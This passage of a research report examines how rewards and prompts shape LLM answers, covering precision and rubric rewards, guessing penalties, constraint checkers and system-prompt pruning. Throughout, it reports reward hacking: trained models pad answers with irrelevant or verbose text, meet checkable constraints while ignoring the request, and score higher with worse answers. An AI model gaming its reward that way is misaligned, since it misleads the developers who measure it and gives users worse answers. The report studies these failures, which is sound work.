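Even without a bonus, the formula doesn't always reward saying less. If a new claim has a probability p of being true, the expected score after adding it is (F + p)/(T + 2). This is higher than the current score exactly when

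p > F/(T + 1)

so adding a claim pays if it is more likely to be true than the answer's current score. For an answer that scores 0.45, a claim with a 60 percent chance of being true raises the expected score. For an answer that scores 0.90, the same claim lowers it. A model that makes many errors can therefore gain by adding fairly safe claims, and it has less and less reason to add them as its answers improve.

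In the first of two training stages, the researchers generated ten answers to each question and trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the most precise one. On six sets of test questions, this raised average precision from 45.0 to 55.9 percent but reduced the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. The researchers warn about this loss of detail and report that many earlier studies had the same problem.

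They then used reinforcement learning with several versions of the reward. The win rates below come from GPT-4o, which compared each answer with one from the original model.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
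| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points and more than halved the number of unsupported claims. Detail didn't fall in this run either, since the answers contained more supported claims than the original model's. Yet GPT-4o rated the original model's answers better more often than not. Chen and colleagues attribute this to some of the added facts having little to do with the question.

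In one of Chen and colleagues' early experiments, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney. It said that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and very precise, but only its first sentence was about Wildes. Chen and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a model could score highly on both precision and detail by answering every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article.

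Adding a bonus for detail made the problem worse. Precision rose to 74.5 percent, the highest in the table, but the win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, fell to 36.9 percent, the lowest. A developer who tracked only precision and the number of supported claims would have chosen this model over the one trained on precision alone.

The relevance reward added 0.1 to the score if a language model judged the answer better than one from a reference model. With it, precision still rose by 23.1 points, and the win rate was 54.4 percent. The larger bonus for detail brought back some of the irrelevance, even with the relevance reward. Chen and colleagues consider two combinations reasonable: precision with relevance, and all three rewards with the smaller bonus for detail. The choice depends on whether a user prefers a more accurate answer or one with more related information.

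Some of the improvement in the win rate is unsurprising, since the relevance reward trains the model to win similar comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B was the judge during training and GPT-4o was the judge in the final test, so the model is less likely to have merely learned one judge's preferences. A preference for long answers doesn't explain the pattern either, since the least popular answers made about 49 claims on average and the most popular about 40. But the researchers didn't check the results with human raters, which they say would have cost too much, and a judge's ratings could fit the researchers' view of relevance without matching what users want.

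Controlling length doesn't solve the problem. In another version of the experiment, Chen and colleagues trained on pairs of answers that differed in precision but had nearly equal lengths. The resulting model had a precision of 67.8 percent, about the same as the model trained with the relevance reward, but it won only 37.8 percent of comparisons.

### Rewarding recall as well

Rewarding recall requires a list of what an answer should contain, and such lists rarely exist for open questions. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds one from the model's own knowledge. The method samples eight answers to a question from the untrained model, extracts their claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become the checklist.

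Suppose the checklist has 10 facts and a new answer states 6 of them correctly, contradicts 1 and omits 3. Its recall is 6/10, or 60 percent, and its precision on the facts it mentions is 6/7, or 86 percent. An answer that correctly stated only one of the facts would have a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 10 percent. Adding facts about immigration law wouldn't raise either score unless they were on the list. A separate trained model estimates whether the answer's claims are true, including those that aren't on the list. Without such a check, a model rewarded for covering the list could add any number of false claims without penalty.

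Li, Wang and colleagues report that training with rewards based on FActScore consistently traded recall for precision, while training with their combined reward balanced the two better. Their checklist contains only facts that the model could already state before training, so it can't show that an answer lacks an important fact if the model never mentions that fact. For example, if the model knows almost nothing about Leon Wildes, the checklist for him will be nearly empty.

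### Guessing and silence

The opposite mistake is to count correct answers and ignore errors. OpenAI argues that models make things up partly because most benchmarks do this. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, and one that admits it doesn't know gets nothing. OpenAI illustrates this with two of its models' results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
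|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy overall, but gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46 percent of the questions it answered, compared with 24 percent for o4-mini. A user who believes the model's answers would be misled nearly three times as often by o4-mini.

The comparison shows that an accuracy score doesn't separate wrong answers from admissions of not knowing. It is weaker evidence that such scores cause guessing, because the two models differ in more than how often they guess. OpenAI also traces false statements to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows regular patterns that a model can learn, but an obscure person's birthday doesn't. Later training should teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, and OpenAI argues that accuracy-only benchmarks discourage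 this.

OpenAI wants the main benchmarks to penalise confident errors more than uncertainty, and to give partial credit for uncertainty where it is appropriate. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, no answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −k. By the same reasoning as with the bugs, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is more than k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50 percent if k is 1 and 75 percent if k is 3. If k is 0, the model should always guess. Under this scoring, o4-mini ranks above gpt-5-thinking-mini only if k is below about 0.04.

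A larger penalty can make never answering the highest-scoring policy. With k = 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51. A model that never answered would score 0 and beat both, despite being useless. Partial credit for admitting uncertainty would increase its lead unless the credit depended on whether the uncertainty was justified.

Whether training with such a penalty teaches a model to stop answering depends on how well it can distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. Suppose a model would answer 30 percent of the training questions correctly. If it assigns the same confidence to every answer, answering has an expected score of −0.4 when k = 1, and training will push it to stop answering altogether. If it can identify a third of the questions as ones it is likely to get right, and it is right on 90 percent of them, answering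 those has an expected score of 0.8. The penalty then removes mostly wrong answers.

Ellinger and Groh encountered both problems with factual questions that weren't about dates or places. To compare two answers to these questions, they ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, and considered specificity only if both answers were correct. Under this rule, generic answers, such as "an author" to a question about who wrote a book, won more often than they lost against every model tested, whether or not it had been through Ellinger and Groh's training. The generic answers said almost nothing, so they avoided the errors that the rule penalised.

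Their training had the reverse effect on Gemma 4 31B. On types of question it had not seen in training, its accuracy rose from 25.4 to 36.2 percent, but the original model's answers won more comparisons. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons that the trained model lost, the original had declined to answer and the trained model had given a wrong answer. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this. Ellinger and Groh suspect they may have set the threshold too low by training the model to answer whenever 16 of 20 samples agreed, but they didn't try a higher one.

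## Scoring answers against several criteria at once

If a measure leaves out something users need, the obvious fix is to add one for it. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, notes that a diverse set of reward signals can reduce the problems of optimising a single objective. He adds that a popular way to provide such a set is a *rubric*, a list of criteria against which a judge scores an answer. Chen and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they rewarded precision, detail and relevance together.

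Here is a rubric someone might write for the question about cleaning a toilet with bleach:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Warns against combining bleach with acids or ammonia | 4 |
| Says that bleach is suitable | 2 |
| Advises opening a window | 1 |
| Advises wearing gloves | 1 |
| Advises keeping children and pets away | 1 |
| Says how long to leave the bleach before flushing | 1 |

The 23-word answer scores 7 out of 10 and the 6-word answer scores 2, so the rubric ranks these two correctly. But the 68-word answer also scores 7, because the rubric has no criterion for filler.

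### From a checklist to a reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning uses such lists to train models on questions that have no single correct answer:

1. For each training question, people or a language model write a rubric and give each criterion a weight.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the question.
3. An LLM judge, called the grader, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
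4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and divides by the total weight. The result, called coverage, is the answer's reward.
5. A training algorithm, usually GRPO, makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Coverage is a form of recall. Every criterion in the bleach rubric is met by including something in the answer. An extra sentence can meet another criterion, but it can't undo one already met unless it contradicts what the answer said earlier. Suppose an extra sentence has a 5 percent chance of meeting a criterion worth a tenth of the points. Adding it raises the expected reward by 0.005 without any penalty, so to maximise its reward the model should keep adding such sentences. An answer that met all six criteria and also falsely claimed that bleach dissolves limescale would get full marks.

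Real rubrics have the same slant. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from rubrics for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the shares were 76.1 and 22.5 percent. The researchers point out that a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain, but hardly every way it could be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

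### Weak graders and incomplete rubrics

A model trained on a rubric can get a higher score for a worse answer either because the grader misapplies the rubric or because the rubric itself is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on medical and science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but more expensive. A panel of three stronger models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

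With the weaker grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. The researchers looked at the criteria the grader had begun to credit since the previous check. In the medical run, all three panel members rejected 39 percent of these new credits early in training and 65 percent by the end. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Both graders erred by giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferring claims the answer didn't make, and accepting a mention of the right topic in place of the specific point.

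A better grader therefore helps, but it can't add criteria missing from the rubric. After medical training with the stronger grader, the model produced answers that the panel, using the rubric, preferred to the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. On 7-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

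The experiment doesn't prove that the shortage of negative criteria caused the decline, because the researchers didn't train on rebalanced rubrics and trained each configuration only once. But the results fit their explanation. The share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of negative criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

### Making unnecessary text costly

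Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same small model on the same collection of medical rubrics. The standard coverage reward raised recall from 22.6 to 35.7 percent, but precision, which they define as the share of the answer that is both necessary and correct, fell from 46.6 to 25.5 percent. This measure is stricter than factual precision because true but irrelevant sentences lower it.

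Their remedy is to put this precision into the reward. They calculate it as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence each, and discards greetings and headings.
2. The grader finds the units that satisfy each criterion. Each criterion has one point of credit, which those units share equally, so if three sentences give the same warning, each gets a third of a point.
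3. The grader chooses a credit threshold for the answer, and units that reach it count as necessary.
4. The grader separately checks whether each unit is factually correct.
5. Precision is the number of units that are both necessary and correct, divided by the total number of units.

The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1 this is the ordinary F1 score, and a larger β gives more weight to recall. An answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.2 has an F1 of 0.33, while one with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.62. A coverage reward would score the first answer higher.

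The table gives results on medical questions held out from training. GPT-5.4 judged the answers. To get the win rates, it compared them with the original model's answers without seeing the rubric.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Win rate on HealthBench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 7.1% | 9,195 |
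| Coverage, plus two generic criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 18.5% | 8,457 |
| Coverage, with criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 22.1% | 8,736 |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 71.6% | 3,584 |
| F1, with the two generic criteria as precision | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 63.4% | 4,312 |
| F1, with shared credit | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 74.1% | 3,533 |

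Ryu and colleagues report that the win rate rose from 10.6 to 68.0 percent, and from 22.1 to 74.1 percent on HealthBench. The lower figures are for the best coverage reward, which adds criteria throughout training by comparing new answers with the original model's. Compared with the standard coverage reward, the improvement is larger and the answers are 2.6 times shorter.

The two generic criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. Adding them to the sum barely improved results on the held-out medical questions, but using the same two ideas to calculate precision raised the win rate to 44.0 percent. One likely reason is that the sum applied each criterion to the answer as a whole. An answer with one false claim failed just as an answer with twenty did, so a model that had already failed could keep adding text without lowering its score further.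 When the grader checks each unit, every bad sentence lowers the score.

A simpler reward did nearly as well as the F1 reward on win rate. For this reward, the grader judged which of two answers was better overall, considering coverage, necessity and correctness together. The F1 reward's clearest advantage over it was higher recall on the held-out questions. Training for F1 largely preserved the model's factual correctness but didn't improve it. On a 7-point scale, the original model scored 4.90 for factual correctness, compared with 3.77 after training for coverage and 4.81 after training for F1.

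One of the researchers' examples shows how extra text can introduce an error. When asked for the work done by a force around a circle, the model trained for coverage correctly calculated 2π. It then added a verification step that wrongly described the force as conservative, which would make the work zero, but still gave 2π as its final answer. The model trained for F1 stopped at the correct result.

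The study mainly tested one small model, and language models made all the judgements. The training grader's decisions about necessity correlated at only 0.53 with the majority judgement of three frontier models. The benefit was smaller on science questions, where the win rate rose from 38.6 percent under the coverage reward to 61.5 percent with β = 1.25. On a separate science benchmark, the win rate rose from 16.1 to 67.1 percent, but recall fell from 64.4 to 58.9 percent.

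### Meeting the constraint and neglecting the task

Developers can avoid most grading errors by using criteria that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, but these criteria have more serious omissions.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, introduced IFBench, which adds constraints of this kind to ordinary requests, such as using twice as many statements as questions. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 with a reward that depended only on whether its answers met similar constraints. Its score on IFBench rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval, which compares the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

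In one prompt, the model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The answer also had to contain at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted sections. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and didn't attempt the calculation.

Pyatkin and colleagues then added a general reward model. An answer that earned some reward for meeting its constraints gained 1 more if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost 0.5 otherwise. This brought the AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6 but lowered the IFBench score to 30, erasing about three-quarters of the model's gain on the constraints. Some of that gain may have been possible only because the model had stopped answering the question.

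Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same conflict in five newer training set-ups. On average, training on constraints raised the score for meeting them from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while an LLM judge's rating of how well the answers met the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Much larger models can also get full marks for almost empty answers. When a request also required the answer to include exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The checker passed it, but three LLM judges gave it an average of 2.00, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

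Yoon and colleagues also tried adding a measure of whether the answer suited the request. They used the untrained model to calculate how probable the answer would be if the prompt contained only the request, and rewarded more probable answers. With this added reward, Qwen3-1.7B's quality rating fell from 3.98 before training to 1.91, slightly below the 2.16 that resulted from rewarding constraints alone. Its answers more than tripled in length and became repetitive, because a phrase is easy to predict once the model has written it several times.

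Rewarding answers whose probability fell within a set range worked better than an open-ended reward. For each request, the researchers set the range's two ends by measuring how probable the untrained model's own answer was when it wrote with the constraints and without them. Answers within the range got a fixed bonus if they met at least one constraint, and answers above it got no reward. Qwen3-1.7B's quality rating stayed at 4.01, and its constraint score rose from 22.2 to 28.8, well short of the 41.4 it reached when only constraints counted.

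### Sums, harmonic means and minimum thresholds

How a developer combines the same criteria can change which answer scores highest. The table shows three invented answers, each scored in three ways. In the last column, an answer's score is its recall, but only if its precision is at least 0.4.

| Recall | Precision | Average | Harmonic mean | Recall with a precision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
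| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

In an average, as in any weighted sum, a gain on one criterion can fully offset a loss on another. The balanced answer in the middle row therefore gets the same score as the very sparse one below it. The harmonic mean gives more credit for improving whichever quality is weaker. At the original model's average scores in the study by Ryu and colleagues, an extra point of recall raises F1 about four times as much as an extra point of precision. This may explain why, when they replaced F1 with a simple average, precision rose by 2.1 points but recall fell by 6.3.

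If an answer falls below a minimum threshold, high scores on other criteria can't make up for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Other criteria count only once the answer has passed this test. In the bleach rubric, the warning would be essential, so an answer that left it out would get no reward, however much advice it gave about gloves.

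*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the best evidence that compensation can do harm. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of medical criteria. Its coverage on HealthBench rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The physicians' criteria test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral to a doctor not be buried in verbose text.

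The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. They then grouped the same criteria, without changing their wording, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Training on this reward recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42 percent recovered almost none, so length alone wasn't the problem.

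Suppose four criteria have equal weights and the model meets each one independently. If the reward is a sum, making one criterion 10 percentage points more likely adds the same amount to the expected reward however often the model meets the others. If the four are grouped, so that the model earns their combined weight only by meeting all of them, the value of that improvement depends on the other three. It adds half as much as under the sum if the model meets each of the others half the time, and nearly three times as much if it meets each of them 90 percent of the time. The model therefore gains more by completing one group than by meeting only the easy criteria in several.

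Strict groups and thresholds also have a drawback. If every answer to a question falls below the threshold, they all score zero and GRPO has no differences to learn from. The full method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which adds to each group a condition that voids the group's credit, raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Both were better than with the sum, but appropriateness was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Asking the grader to score the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40 percent of the loss, about as much as the full method.

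Criteria with equal weights in a sum may still have unequal influence on the total. Suppose a grader gives continuous scores, and answers that mention gloves score 30 points higher on that criterion than answers that don't, while clear explanations score 10 points higher than unclear ones. With equal weights, gloves have three times the influence of clarity. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured such gaps for one grader and found an average of about 22 points, with a standard deviation of about 9. When they equalised the gaps, the share of groups of answers that the grader ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the noise in it. They got better results by limiting how much any one criterion could separate two answers.

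A plain sum also ignores dependencies between criteria, as *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out. For example, an explanation of why mixing cleaners is dangerous is worth less if the answer never tells the user not to mix them.

By contrast, *From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports that neither special weights nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved rubric-based evaluation, and that the design of the criteria mattered more. These results are compatible with the training experiments, because an evaluation scores answers that already exist, while training gives a model thousands of opportunities to find whichever criteria are easiest to meet. A method of combining scores may therefore seem harmless in an evaluation but still be a poor reward for training.

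### What the list leaves out

Adding criteria can help considerably when they cover most of what users want. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two LLM judges that saw no rubric preferred the model trained on a weighted sum in nearly every comparison of creative and other writing, although they preferred the original model's medical answers. Even an incomplete rubric is a better measure than word count if it includes the warning about toxic gas.

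Developers can also make a list of criteria harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores answers on a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that a model can't easily rely on a fixed template. But this doesn't identify criteria missing from the list.

A precision reward can make an omission from the rubric more harmful. Suppose the bleach rubric has only two criteria: the answer says bleach is suitable, and it advises opening a window. Under a coverage reward, an answer with one sentence for each scores 1, and adding a warning about toxic gas doesn't change the score. Under the reward used by Ryu and colleagues, the warning counts as unnecessary because it meets neither criterion. Precision falls from 1 to 2/3 and F1 from 1 to 0.8, so the model scores higher if it leaves the warning out.

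Adding criteria therefore removes the failures that developers foresee, but can still reward the model for sacrificing qualities that aren't on the list. To find out which qualities have suffered, developers need some judgements from people or models that haven't seen the criteria, as in the comparisons by Mahmoud and colleagues. If developers then use those judgements as another reward, they will need a new check on that reward too.

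## Controlling answers through prompts, settings and training

A user who gets answers that are too long can change the prompt. A developer can also change a setting, or generate several answers and keep the best. Only someone who can alter the weights can change the training.

| Lever | What it can fix | What it costs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Habits and omissions that someone can describe in words | Little, but each new instruction can weaken the others | The model misreads it, or a new model no longer needs it |
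| Length or effort setting | The default level of detail | Almost nothing | It can't specify which content to keep |
| Choosing among several answers | Good answers that the model writes only occasionally | Several times the computation, and a reliable score | It favours answers that the score overrates |
| Training | Habits that persist whatever the prompt | Data, computation and repeated evaluation | It changes other traits for every user |

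### Limits and directions

The instruction "use at most 60 words" sets a limit. Answers of 23 and 60 words both meet it, so the instruction gives the model no reason to cut a warning from an answer that already fits. Under "be as concise as possible", every further cut counts as an improvement, even if it removes the warning.

If a developer is unsure what length limit to set, a loose limit is safer than a tight one. In the invented example of value per word, the best answer had 69 words. If a model fills a limit of 100 words, the reader loses about 4 points of net value compared with that answer. With a limit of 20 words, the reader loses at least 17 points, because the model can't write the best answer. The limits that Anthropic withdrew from Claude Code may have been too tight for some tasks.

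The difference matters most when the model revises its answer repeatedly or a developer generates many answers and keeps the shortest. Support for limits comes mostly from theory and training experiments, not from direct comparisons of the two wordings in a prompt.

### Reader, purpose and required content

Guides to prompting usually recommend telling the model who the answer is for and why they want it. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared short requests, such as "Plan a vacation in Europe", with versions that added a role or rules, the reader and purpose, and an answer format. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok each did four kinds of task. On a scale from 0 to 8, the short requests averaged 5.67 and the fuller ones 7.50. The fuller prompts also used fewer tokens in total (683 against 962), because the answers were shorter. A third version, in which the model asked questions before answering,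 averaged 6.67 and took nearly twice as many turns.

The people who ran the prompts also scored the answers, so they presumably knew which version they were scoring. The biggest gain, from 4.67 to 7.83, came on a coding task whose short version was "Generate code for user input", which would be too vague for a human programmer as well. Ghosh didn't test the three additions separately, so naming the reader may have contributed a lot or nothing.

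Other common advice is to name what a short answer must keep. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, a guide for developers, recommends asking the model to keep required facts, caveats and next steps, and to trim introductions, repetition and generic reassurance first. This tells the model what to prioritise, which "concise" alone doesn't. OpenAI gives no figures for the effect. The tests of combined style prompts suggest that naming a second trait helps when the model had overlooked it, but helps much less when using words for one trait leaves too few for the other.

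There is better evidence that stating a requirement makes a model more likely to meet it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the requirements for its task, and the researchers used programs and LLM judges to check the answers against all 20. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

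Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percent on average. But in 41.1 percent of cases, the models still met an unstated requirement more than 98 percent of the time. That share was 70.7 percent for formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, and only 22.9 percent for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather. The bleach warning is also conditional, since it matters most when another cleaner is already in the toilet. Specifying such warnings should therefore help developers more than asking for tidy formatting, which the model will probably provide anyway.

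### What each added instruction costs

A developer might respond by stating every requirement. Yang and colleagues found that models met a single stated requirement 98.7 percent of the time on average. With 19 requirements in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. A few requirements conflicted, but compliance also fell for others that had no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's compliance with a request to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percent.

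Suppose a prompt has ten instructions, and adding another makes the model 1 percentage point less likely to follow each of them. On average, each answer will then meet 0.1 fewer of the original requirements. If stating the new requirement raises the model's chance of meeting it from 40 to 90 percent, the average gain is 0.5. If the model already meets it 99 percent of the time without being told, the gain is at most 0.01, and adding the instruction does more harm than good.

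Yang and colleagues tried to use this by searching automatically for the best subset of requirements to state. For Llama 3.3 70B, the search raised the average rate of met requirements by 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by more than 40 percent. The gain was 8.7 points on product descriptions but only 0.7 on travel advice. OpenAI's prompt optimiser, which rewrites a prompt without access to any answers, made the travel prompts about four times as long and slightly less effective.

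In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) measured how compliance falls as instructions are added. They drew between 1 and 20 instructions at random from a pool of 22, such as "use at most 50 words" or "include a section on assumptions", and used programs to check the answers. With one instruction, the three models tested each complied about 96 percent of the time. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60 percent of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43 percent and GPT-5-mini 20 percent.

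Much of this fall was unavoidable, because the researchers didn't screen out instructions that contradict each other. Of the 231 possible pairs of instructions, 15 can't both be followed, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. A random set of five instructions contains 0.65 impossible pairs on average, which could lower compliance by as much as 13 points, about the drop the researchers observed at five instructions. Nine of the impossible pairs involve a request to write the whole answer as JSON, a strict data format. A model that obeys this request in a set of 20 must break about eight others, so it can follow at most about 60 percent of the set.

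The compliance rate therefore depends heavily on which side of a conflict the model chooses, and it counts every instruction equally. A model that drops the JSON request to satisfy the others will score well, even if the software that receives the answer can read only JSON. A developer can resolve the conflict by stating which instruction takes priority. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reorganise each set of instructions and add notes on priority. With 8 to 20 instructions, this raised compliance by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no reliable difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself. Conflicts also matter in less artificial prompts. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that they are an important reason why compliance falls as instructions are added.

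Newer models also struggle to follow very long lists of rules. In the preprint *Prompt Design at Scale*, which has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check. Once the list reached 80 rules, no model produced an answer that followed all of them. A model could still have followed most of the rules in each answer. If it followed each rule independently 95 percent of the time, it would follow all 80 in fewer than 2 percent of answers.

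Averages can also hide the loss of one important instruction. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 followed a limit on characters per line 99 and 97 percent of the time when it was the only instruction, but only 20 and 2 percent of the time when it was combined with five others. These are old models, but the result is a good reason to check critical instructions separately.

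Models can also follow instructions less closely as a conversation goes on. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reviews work in which compliance with several constraints fell by more than 38 percent between the first turn and the last. It also reports that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90 to 100 percent. OpenAI, however, recommends stating each instruction only once for GPT-5.6. Both could be right if recent models need fewer reminders, so developers should test repetition on the model they use.

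### One prompt rewritten

Suppose the developer of a cleaning assistant has written this system prompt:

> Answer questions about cleaning. Be as concise as possible.

Here is a possible replacement:

> You answer questions from people who are cleaning at home and usually have the product in their hand. Give the answer first. Use at most 60 words unless safety requires more. Include any warning about injury or damage, even if the user didn't ask. If the question contains a mistake, correct it. Leave out greetings, praise and repetition.

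| Change | Reason | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the reader | Helps the model judge what to explain | Weak: Ghosh tested this only together with other additions |
| Replaces "as concise as possible" with a limit | Removes the incentive to keep cutting | Indirect, from training experiments |
| Allows more words for safety | Prevents the limit from removing a warning | Weak: the Claude Code case fits, but has other possible causes |
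| Requires warnings | Models often miss conditional requirements | Good: Yang and colleagues compared stated and unstated requirements |
| Asks for corrections | Brevity can make models accept false premises | Good for the problem, none for this remedy |
| Names the filler to cut | Makes other content less likely to go first | Mixed: Gemma-2-9B sometimes dropped explanations too |

The answer should come first because the reader is about to act, though this judgement about the reader is not based on an experiment. Of the three bleach answers at the start of the report, only the 23-word one follows all of these instructions. The 6-word answer lacks the warning, and the 68-word answer exceeds the limit because of filler. The new prompt has more instructions than the old one, which might weaken some other behaviour. The developer can find out only by testing it.

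### Rules and judgement

Some developers have recently deleted instructions instead. In Anthropic's July 2026 post *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, Thariq Shihipar reports that the company removed more than 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. *Context engineering* means choosing all the text a model receives, including standing instructions, tool descriptions and saved notes.

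In the old prompt, Anthropic told Claude to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. Shihipar explains that this prevented many incorrect comments by older models, but was wrong when a user wanted documentation or the code was unusually complex. In the new prompt, Anthropic asks for code that matches the "comment density, naming, and idiom" of the code around it. Anthropic also found requests that contained both an instruction to provide appropriate documentation and a ban on comments. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but resolving the conflict took effort.

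In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic gives another example. Claude Code's prompt had told the model to always verify changes to a user interface, which was unnecessary when someone only wanted to correct a few words on a button. Wu recommends looking for ways a well-intentioned person could misread an instruction, and softening the wording until it is true in every case.

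If all mistakes are equally bad, a rule that is right 90 percent of the time helps a model that judges correctly 80 percent of the time but hurts one that judges correctly 95 percent of the time. A useful rule can therefore become harmful as models improve. Wu says that Anthropic still gives older models the full system prompt, which fits this reasoning.

The evidence is Anthropic's own, and "no measurable loss" depends on what the evaluations could detect. Several weeks of internal tests had not detected the harm from the length limits in April. When Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a change to the prompt improved the results, Wu said no. She said the evaluations mainly measure whether Claude completes the task, and the team is still building tests for behaviour that annoys users. Anthropic also removed examples and duplicates at the same time, and moved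 some detailed instructions into files that the model loads when it needs them, so the result doesn't show that judgement alone can replace the deleted rules.

OpenAI reports a similar result for GPT-5.6. In a sample of its internal coding tests, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent and cut tokens by 41 to 66 percent. OpenAI says these ranges are only directional and advises keeping instructions that meet a product requirement or correct a measured fault.

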